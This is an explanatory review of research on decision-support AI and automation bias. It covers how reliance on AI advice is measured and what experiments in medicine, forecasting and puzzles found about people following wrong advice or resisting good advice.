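# Decision-support AI and human judgment: how advice meant to assist comes to replace independent evaluation

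## What is decision-support AI, and how would we know if it was displacing judgment?

Decision-support AI is software that advises a person on a case while that person keeps the formal power to decide. For example, a radiologist might read a scan on which a program has already drawn a box around a suspicious patch, or a loan officer might see a credit score next to an application. The person approves the result and is accountable for it, but the software has influenced what they think. Psychologists and engineers have studied this arrangement since at least the 1990s, at first largely in cockpits and control rooms, and doctors, lawyers and computer scientists have since joined them. Much of their work concerns the worry that people can stop assessing the evidence themselves while still signing off on the decision. Whether that has happened in a given hospital or courtroom is hard to establish,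 in large part because of what researchers choose to measure.

### Kinds of advice and steps of a decision

Advice here means any output meant to inform a decision. The simplest kind is an alert, such as a bank's text message flagging a card payment as possible fraud. A risk score expresses the likelihood of a bad outcome as a number or a category. Lenders have used credit scores this way for decades. A ranking puts cases in order, as when recruitment software sorts two hundred applicants and the manager starts reading at the top. A recommendation names an option, such as a satnav's proposed route. Language models have made summaries common. One might condense a patient's long record to half a page before an appointment. The newest kind is analysis by an agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. A couple choosing a heat pump might ask one to find local installers, read the reviews,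 work out the running costs and draft a decision.

These differ in how much of the decision they affect. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered engineers a basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It lists four functions, in the order in which people handle information: gathering it, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. The fraud alert helps mostly with gathering, since it picks one payment out of hundreds for a person to look at. A risk score interprets information, and a satnav route is a ready-made choice. A system is decision support only if the person still does the acting, so a default that takes effect unless somebody objects is a borderline case.

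Advice can take over much of a decision without recommending anything. For example, a doctor who reads only a half-page summary will not consider an allergy it leaves out. The heat-pump agent takes over more of the decision, because it gathers and interprets the information and makes most of the choices before the couple approve or reject the result.

### Augmenting, replacing, displacing

The ideal behind such tools is older than most of the technology. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed using computers for "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), the version he published a year later, listed faster and better comprehension first among the capabilities to be increased. A tool that produced better decisions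 while its user understood less would not meet Engelbart's standard.

The language has hardly changed since. Companies sell "copilots" and "assistants". Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, quote one of the best-known definitions of human-centred AI, which includes the phrase "amplifying, augmenting, and enhancing human performance". Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, say that one of the field's main challenges is to build systems that complement human decision-making rather than simply replace it. They also note that lawmakers emphasise human oversight, meaning that a person can check and reverse what an AI system proposes.

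A promise that AI will not replace people is weaker than it sounds, because the AI can still displace their judgment. A system replaces a person when it makes the decision alone. It displaces their judgment when the person still formally decides but their own evaluation contributes less to the outcome. An employer can see replacement in the payroll, but displacement leaves the payroll, job titles and signatures unchanged. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned and more than a hundred experts helped to write, lists effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy under separate headings.

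In early engineering research, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation is often best for tasks that need no flexibility and where the system rarely fails. Designers tend to keep a person in the loop when the setting is changeable and the case may not fit the rules. These are the jobs where independent evaluation (a person's own assessment of the evidence, formed without being led by the advice) has most to add.

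### Errors on both sides

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on a series of laboratory studies, Skitka divided its consequences into two types of error. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist hands over two drugs that clash because no warning appeared. They commit a commission error when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The distinction matters in practice because omission errors leave little trace, since there is no bad advice to find afterwards.

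More recent work usually uses the term "reliance." *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people use AI advice well. The older, simpler way of scoring such experiments uses four cells.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
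| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Justified override |

An override is any decision that departs from the advice, so overrides appear in both cells of the right-hand column. Under-reliance can have many causes, including algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

The table omits trust because trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that either can occur without the other. Someone may think highly of a system because it usually agrees with them, while someone else may distrust a system but have to use it. A survey in which nurses report healthy scepticism about an alert is therefore poor evidence of what they do when it goes off.

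### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinic's AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor working alone is right on 80, including 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. Then both are right on 74 cases, only the AI on 16, only the doctor on 6, and neither on 4. How well the two do together depends on how the doctor uses the AI's advice.

| How the doctor uses the advice | Cases right | AI errors caught (of 6) | Own errors corrected (of 16) | Agreement with the AI |
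|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80 | 6 | 0 | 78% |
| Always follows it | 90 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| Follows it only when it is better | 96 | 6 | 16 | 94% |
| Catches all 6 errors, but also refuses good advice 6 times | 90 | 6 | 10 | 88% |

Always following the advice raises accuracy from 80 to 90. An audit of outcomes would count this as a success, and for the average patient it is one. But the doctor's six catches are all lost, and those were the only cases in which having a doctor improved on the AI's own result. A score of 90 only matches the AI alone. Ideal selective use would reach 96, which is complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

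The doctor in the last row of the table also scores 90, but she has been evaluating cases all along. She catches six of the AI's errors and rejects six pieces of good advice, so accuracy alone would not distinguish her from the colleague who copies everything. The difference would show if the AI got worse, say after a software update or a change in the mix of patients, because the copier's accuracy would fall exactly as far as the AI's.

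In a laboratory experiment, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, an average of 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The overall score alone would not have shown that the students with the aid were less vigilant.

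Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, put numbers on how much it hides. They design tests for employers who want to know how well a candidate works with an AI assistant, and their difficulty is that a candidate can paste the task into the assistant and send back whatever comes out. They call the success rate of that strategy the "AI floor". If *c* is the floor and *F* is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, the chance of success is

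$$P = c + (1 - c)F$$

In the clinic example, the floor is 0.9, and a doctor who catches 6 of the AI's 10 errors has an *F* of 0.6. The doctor's score is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, the ideal score from before. Peh and colleagues show that the floor multiplies what each item reveals about the person by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is the floor and *P* is the score. This is 1 − 0.9/0.96, or one sixteenth, so a supervisor who reviews this doctor's results learns about a sixteenth as much from each case as she would if copying the AI earned nothing. The better the AI gets, the less she learns. Part of their remedy is to measure the person's own understanding separately, with the AI switched off.

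Peh and colleagues report that in many experiments, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but often do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

How often staff's final decisions match the AI's recommendations is the easiest thing for an organisation to log, but it doesn't show whether staff are thinking for themselves. Critics tend to mistake a high rate for proof of rubber-stamping, and managers tend to mistake a moderate one for proof of independent thinking.

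The doctor who ignores the advice still agrees with the AI on 78 of 100 cases. Two competent judges of the same evidence will mostly agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, if two readers work independently and are right on 80% and 79% of yes-or-no cases, they will both be right on about 63% and both wrong on about 4%, so they will agree on about 67%.

Those are close to the figures in one of the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed. Twelve radiologists looked for lesions in knee MRI scans and were right 79% of the time unaided. A simulated AI with 80% accuracy then gave its diagnosis, and the radiologists gave a final answer. In the other three studies, participants also answered before seeing the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. For each study, the researchers calculated how often the final answer matched the AI's and how often participants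 had changed their answer to match it. They also computed an "influence index", which takes the agreement between final answers and the AI, corrected for chance, and subtracts the same figure for first answers.

| Study | Participants | Final answer matches the AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |
| Spine X-ray | 7 orthopaedists | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
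| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 medical professionals | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy video | 274 specialists and trainees | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |

Agreement with the advice was nearly the same in the MRI and X-ray studies. In the MRI study, the advice changed almost nobody's mind because the radiologists had mostly reached the same answer already. In the X-ray study, about one piece of advice in five changed somebody's mind. Agreement was highest in the endoscopy study, where the advice changed few answers.

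The exact numbers call for caution. The X-ray result comes from seven people reading twelve images each. In the MRI study, the pooled index was zero, but every subgroup by expertise, confidence or skill had a small positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so it is safer to say the AI had very little influence than none. The radiologists in the MRI study under-relied on the AI. When they began with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they usually kept their own.

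Advice can also make people more or less confident without changing their answers. Campagner and colleagues try to detect this by comparing confidence before and after the advice. This is a good idea, but when doctor and AI were both right, their measure counts the reliance as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence rose. An expert who was already right and confident gets no credit if her confidence stays the same. By this measure, the MRI radiologists relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases, but that figure may reflect settled confidence as much as poor use of advice.

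### What a first answer makes possible

This analysis depended on knowing what people thought before they saw the advice. Recording a first answer splits each of the four cells in the earlier table in two. "Advice right and followed" might be a doctor who corrected a mistake because of the advice, or one who was already right. "Advice wrong and followed" might be a doctor who gave up the right answer because of the advice, or one who was already wrong.

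Many recent experiments therefore report two fractions. The first is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they started wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they started right and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found both fractions in about ten of their 22 studies. In the clinic, the fractions distinguish the two doctors who both score 90. The doctor who copies the AI gets 16 out of 16 on the first and 0 out of 6 on the second, while the doctor who argues with it gets 10 out of 16 and 6 out of 6.

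When the answer is a number, such as a price, a forecast or a length of sentence, people can move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that their final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of a possible 30, which is a weight of 0.67. Zero means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that the person adopted it whole. If the same person had moved away from the advice, to 30, the weight would be −0.33. (Some versions of the formula use absolute distances. Those would turn this last case into +0.33 and make a recoil look like mild acceptance.)

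The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A person who goes from 40 to 45 after advice of 41 gets a weight of 5. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases and how to average the rest, and these choices can change the finding. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert, and could then revise. One analysis left out cases where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate, and cut off every weight at 0 and 1. The average weight was highest for the human expert, at 0.44, followed by 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the enterprise AI. The study's main analysis pooled all the rounds by least squares, and the enterprise AI then had the highest weight, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for both the personal AI and the expert.

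The reason is that pooling gives more weight to rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice. In a made-up example, the gap is 10 in one round and the person does not change their forecast, while in another the gap is 40 and the person moves 32 towards the advice. The plain average of the two weights is 0.40, and the pooled estimate is 0.75. Both figures are correct, but the average describes a typical round, while the pooled estimate mostly reflects the rounds with the largest gaps. A claim that people "give AI advice a weight of 0.4" therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. The study's confidence intervals were also wide, at 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert, so the ranking is unsettled under either method.

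### When there is no first answer

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer before showing the advice. Most working systems show the advice without first collecting the person's own answer. For example, an official may see a score as soon as she opens a file, which leaves no record of what she would have thought without it.

A second problem is that making people commit to an answer before they see advice is a known way to make them think before accepting it, called cognitive forcing. Experiments designed this way probably reduce reliance, so their figures may understate how much people rely on advice that arrives together with the evidence. Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or paid online workers, often doing tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake.

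The alternative is to compare people who see the advice with similar people who do not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to estimate acceptance from this comparison. The starting point for each case is the share of the unaided group who disagreed with what the AI would have recommended. The acceptance rate is the fraction of that disagreement that disappears in the group with AI. If 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case and only 10% of advised people do, disagreement fell by 30 points out of a possible 40, so the acceptance rate is 0.75. Cases count as zero if the unaided group already unanimously agreed with the AI or if advised people moved away from the recommendation.

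To measure how advice affects decisions, researchers have to assign it at random. Hospitals that buy a system differ from those that do not in money, staff and patients, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of those differences to the AI. Even a randomised comparison gives only group averages. It can show that advice changed three decisions in ten, but not which three, so an individual official cannot learn from it whether the advice changed her own judgment.

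### When nobody knows the right answer

Measuring over-reliance, under-reliance, complementarity or the pair of fractions requires someone to mark the advice right or wrong. This is possible for a fracture but harder for bail, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether he would have come back to court. It is impossible for decisions such as whether to leave a job, or which of two good candidates a school should hire. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have built and tested these measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed answer, and have done very little work on the open-ended output of generative AI, which is now the kind of advice most people get. With such output, two summaries of the same case file can both be accurate and still lead a reader to different decisions.

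*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and stated values match their own to different degrees. It cites earlier findings that AI advice can shift moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and that people may accept it despite reservations about the system. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely once they agree with its conclusion. Scoring only final answers would miss this effect, because the person's answer stays the same.

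Some measures of advice's influence don't require an answer key. Researchers can calculate the weight of advice, count the share of people who switch, or compare advised people with an unadvised group. They can also randomise the content of the advice, as one trial did with the preferences of an AI agent, and see whether people's decisions follow. Any of these can show that the advice changed a decision, and by how much. Whether it should have done so has to be argued for the particular case, unless the experiment has an answer key that settles the question in advance.

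## How often do people follow advice that is wrong, and when do they resist it?

To measure how often people follow wrong advice, researchers can take cases whose answers they already know, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how many people go along with it. Two experiments from 2026, one of which used an AI's natural errors instead of planted ones, gave figures of 7% and 80%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers chose different denominators.

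### What wrong advice does to accuracy

In the flight-simulator study from the previous section (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with the monitoring aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The participants were undergraduates, so the result may not hold for professionals.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

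| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A department that checked its results only while the AI was working well would therefore conclude that its beginners read images as well as its veterans. The study only compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell from it how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

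Those were commission errors. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on another reading experiment, gives a comparable result for omission errors. The median reader caught 71% of cancers overall but only 39% of those the AI had failed to mark.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in evaluating a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got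 versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

That 14-point difference is an average over cases with and without errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 29 points. If the doctors who never consulted the model were also unaffected, the difference among those who did was about 41 points. These figures are rough because each step assumes something about where the mistakes fell, but they show how much smaller an average can make the effect look.

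The trial found that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. Because it had no group without AI, it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

### How 7% and 80% can both be right

The 7% comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a working model, with no errors planted by the researchers. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that a common DNA test needs. In 38 of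 the 560 judgments made with AI, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the others. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time.

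The clinic from the previous section shows how the choice of denominator changes the measured rate. Its AI was wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and the doctor alone would have been right on 6 of those 10. If she copies every recommendation, she follows wrong advice 10 times out of 10 by Shaw and Nave's method, a rate of 100%. By the method used in the pathologist study, she gives up a right answer in 6 of 100 judgments, and this 6% rate is lower than the pathologists' even though she defers completely.

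The 7% rate isn't necessarily low. Interpreting it requires knowing how often an expert was right alone while the AI was wrong, since only those judgments could have been counted. If there were 200 of them, the experts followed the AI in 19%, and if there were 100, they followed it in 38%. The 7% could also overstate the AI's influence, because someone who estimates the same image twice without advice may give one estimate above 25% and one below. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how often that happens.

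Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found across several medical specialties. This is some reassurance that the result wasn't a fluke. But any rate calculated over all judgments depends on how often the system errs, so a hospital can learn little from this range about a system with a different error rate.

The 80% also changes with the denominator. Here are four ways to summarise the first puzzle experiment.

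| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted, when the person had opened the chat and got a wrong answer | 80% |
| Wrong answers adopted, among all puzzles where the chatbot would have been wrong | 42% |
| Wrong answers adopted, among all puzzles | about 21% |
| Fall in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot | 14 points |

The last row comes closest to measuring displacement. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to a chatbot that was wrong solved 31.5%. This 14.3-point gap is much smaller than 42 points because the planted answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. Many people who took "ten cents" from the chatbot would have written it anyway.

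A chatbot that was wrong half the time still made people better at the task on average. They solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, which gives an overall average of about 51%, 5 points more than people working alone. If people had kept using it in the same way, they would have done better without it only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time. That break-even point is high partly because the puzzles are so hard for people working alone, and I wouldn't expect it to be the same for a task that people usually get right.

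Agreement with wrong advice can also be hard to interpret when the question has only two answers. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, asked 210 nurses and physicians in Germany to judge from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a wound was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. Participants judged six photographs alone and six with an AI recommendation, which was wrong for three. Those with a wound-care certificate agreed with the wrong recommendations 29% of the time, and those without one agreed 46% of the time. The researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement. But someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have agreed with it 50% of the time, so the 46% doesn't by itself show that the AI influenced anybody.

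Better evidence of influence on this task comes from *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with a wrong one. This is a smaller effect than the abstract's phrase "ten times more likely" suggests. For example, if people were right 40% of the time with wrong advice, ten times the odds would mean they were right 87% of the time with correct advice. The effect is still large, and larger than that of any personal characteristic in the analysis, including experience and diagnostic skill.

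### Time limits, money and feedback

Both the pathology and the puzzle researchers tested whether hurrying people makes them more deferential. It seems to, somewhat, depending on the measure. The pathology experts gave up right answers equally often with and without a ten-second countdown, 19 times in 280 judgments in each case. But when they did so under the countdown, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. The countdown also made them move slightly further towards the AI's estimate in general.

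In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy among people with access to the chatbot fell from 52% to 39%, but those who opened the chat adopted wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, deference was higher under time pressure, though the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold increase in the odds.

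The third experiment gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%. So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of all answers.

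Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce deference, and participants did reject wrong answers more often under these conditions. But the same participants also got much better at solving puzzles alone.

| | Working alone | Chatbot wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42% | 31% | 12 points |
| Incentives and feedback | 64% | 46% | 19 points |

The difference in the last column didn't shrink, as it should have if incentives and feedback had made people less vulnerable to wrong advice. It seems to have grown, but that may be noise, because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The safest reading is that motivated people do better in every condition but still do considerably worse when the advice is wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and few jobs offer feedback within seconds.

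### How much expertise helps

Experts follow wrong advice less often than novices in nearly all of these studies. The wound-care certificate still made a difference of about 12 points after Kücking and colleagues adjusted for diagnostic skill, profession, age and other factors. Among the pathology experts, those with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's advice. It is unclear whether expertise removes the problem or only reduces it, and two breast-imaging studies suggest different answers.

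The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were still 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. By contrast, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found almost no drop among senior residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77% of the time with good estimates and 45% with bad ones. Those in their last two years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 91% and 89% of the time.

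One likely reason for the discrepancy is how easily people could check the advice. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. A senior resident could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit a description of an obvious cancer. The confidence ratings show that seniors noticed the bad estimates. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 for good estimates and 1 for bad ones, while the juniors' median fell only from 4 to 3. The radiologists in the mammogram study had to find the contradicting evidence in the image themselves. If this explanation is right, expertise protects people mainly when they can compare the advice with something they're already sure of. But with only ten residents in each group, the study can't measure precisely how often seniors resist bad advice, even though their resistance was near-perfect.

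Expertise in AI is different from expertise in the task. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course in evaluating AI output and still did worse when given flawed recommendations. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied general familiarity with AI in an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore make a complete beginner defer more to AI, although the experiment compared people with different levels of experience and did not train anyone.

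### Resisting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a person more readily than an algorithm for the same mistake.

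Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Rosbach and colleagues put the average weight of advice in that work at about 0.45, compared with a typical 0.3 for advice from people. But professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

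The two findings are easier to reconcile than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's mostly had no record of the algorithm's performance. People may start out fairly trusting but react strongly to mistakes they see. The third puzzle experiment doesn't fit this account well, because participants with feedback could see the chatbot fail on half the puzzles, yet they accepted its right answers more often. Perhaps the difference is that people can easily check a proposed puzzle answer but not a forecast, so someone who has lost faith in a forecaster can only discount everything it produces.

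In medicine, relying too little on AI advice may do at least as much harm as relying on it too much. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so most of what it could have contributed did not reach the physicians' answers. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* draws that conclusion from an experiment in which radiologists and less specialised doctors read head CT scans.

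The pathology experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 judgments, and 38 of those changes were wrong. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Whether the AI helped them therefore depends on the measure, and for a patient whose DNA test depends on the threshold, an estimate on the correct side matters more than a small error.

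Some people follow advice selectively, depending on whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more careful.

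Selective adherence casts doubt on overrides as a safeguard. An official who rejects recommendations mainly when they favour a group she distrusts is using her own judgment, but her decisions could be less fair than the algorithm's.

### From simulated cases to practice

Nearly all of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a working system should produce. The share was 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and about half in the wound, puzzle and resident studies. Researchers do this because, with an AI that errs once in a hundred cases, they would need thousands of judgments to observe a few dozen errors.

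This design can show how much wrong advice changes decisions in a given group, but not how many bad decisions a system causes, because that also depends on how often the system is wrong. If people follow 80% of wrong advice from a system that errs in 2% of cases, they make 1.6 bad decisions per hundred cases. If they follow only 30% of wrong advice from a system that errs half the time, they make 15.

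How often people follow wrong advice may depend on how often the advice is wrong. People who meet frequent and obvious errors have reason to become wary, so experiments with many errors could underestimate how much people defer to a reliable system. Kücking and colleagues cite a study from outside healthcare in which high reliability and long experience with a system were associated with more trust and worse performance. On the other hand, participants in their own study knew that they would get recommendations but not that some would be wrong, which probably made them less careful than a nurse who has seen the system fail.

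Simulations also remove most of what a professional would use to catch an error. The pathology experts were not given the patient's clinical background or other views of the slide. Participants generally can't order another test or ask a colleague, and no patient is harmed if they are careless.

Records from practice avoid some of these problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of computer-read heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. The acceptance rate is a share of wrong readings, so it is more comparable to the 80% from the puzzles than to the 7% from pathology. It is much lower than 80%, but the doctors had a patient in front of them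 and could read the tracing themselves.

The best evidence of a system's overall effect comes from trials in which errors occur at their natural rate. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screening rounds after a clear screen. Even if all those cancers had been visible on the original images, radiologists would have missed a cancer in only about one in 650 women. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images, and no experiment of that size can show how carefully people look when errors are as rare as in the Swedish trial.

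## Why do people defer?

When a system is nearly always right, nearly every check turns out to have been unnecessary, so people with other work to do have good reason to check a more reliable system less. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches any error. If the system errs in one case in 10, people find an error for every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If it errs in one case in 500, each error takes nearly 17 hours to find.

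People may defer to advice because they are inattentive, want to avoid the effort of disagreeing, or stay too close to a number they saw early. They may also combine the advice badly with what they already know, or worry about rejecting it and then being wrong.

### Attention

Psychologists call it complacency when people monitor automation less closely than they should. Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey that explains both through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This explains omission errors particularly well, since a person who isn't looking at part of a scan can't notice that the system failed to mark something there.

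People may defer even without a heavy workload, though. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found automation bias in people with only one task, and suggest that the difficulty of verifying advice may itself be a cause. They also describe the evidence on time pressure as mixed. Some experiments found that people relied on automation more when time was short, and others found that they relied on it less.

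It is also unclear how many correct suggestions people need to see before they start checking an AI's advice less carefully. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) showed participants ten suggestions supposedly made by an AI. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no clear difference to how people handled the other seven. But three cases are very few compared with the thousands that a radiologist reads with the same software.

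### The effort of disagreeing

The same experiment is one of the larger tests of whether effort matters. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for a particular year and type of emission, and participants marked the value correct or incorrect. Half of them only had to click "incorrect" to reject a value, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

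The extra work of entering the right value made people reject fewer suggestions and accept more wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, but their summary leaves out that these people also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

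The experiment made objecting more work, which isn't quite the same as making checking more work. A participant could notice an error and still click "correct" to avoid typing. But having to find the right value may also have led some participants to look at the table more carefully and discover that the AI's value was right after all, which could explain why false objections fell.

Participants' success at checking varied with the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Some participants probably didn't understand the rules, in which case making checking easier wouldn't have helped them. This may also be why a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, although the bonus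 was only 75 pence.

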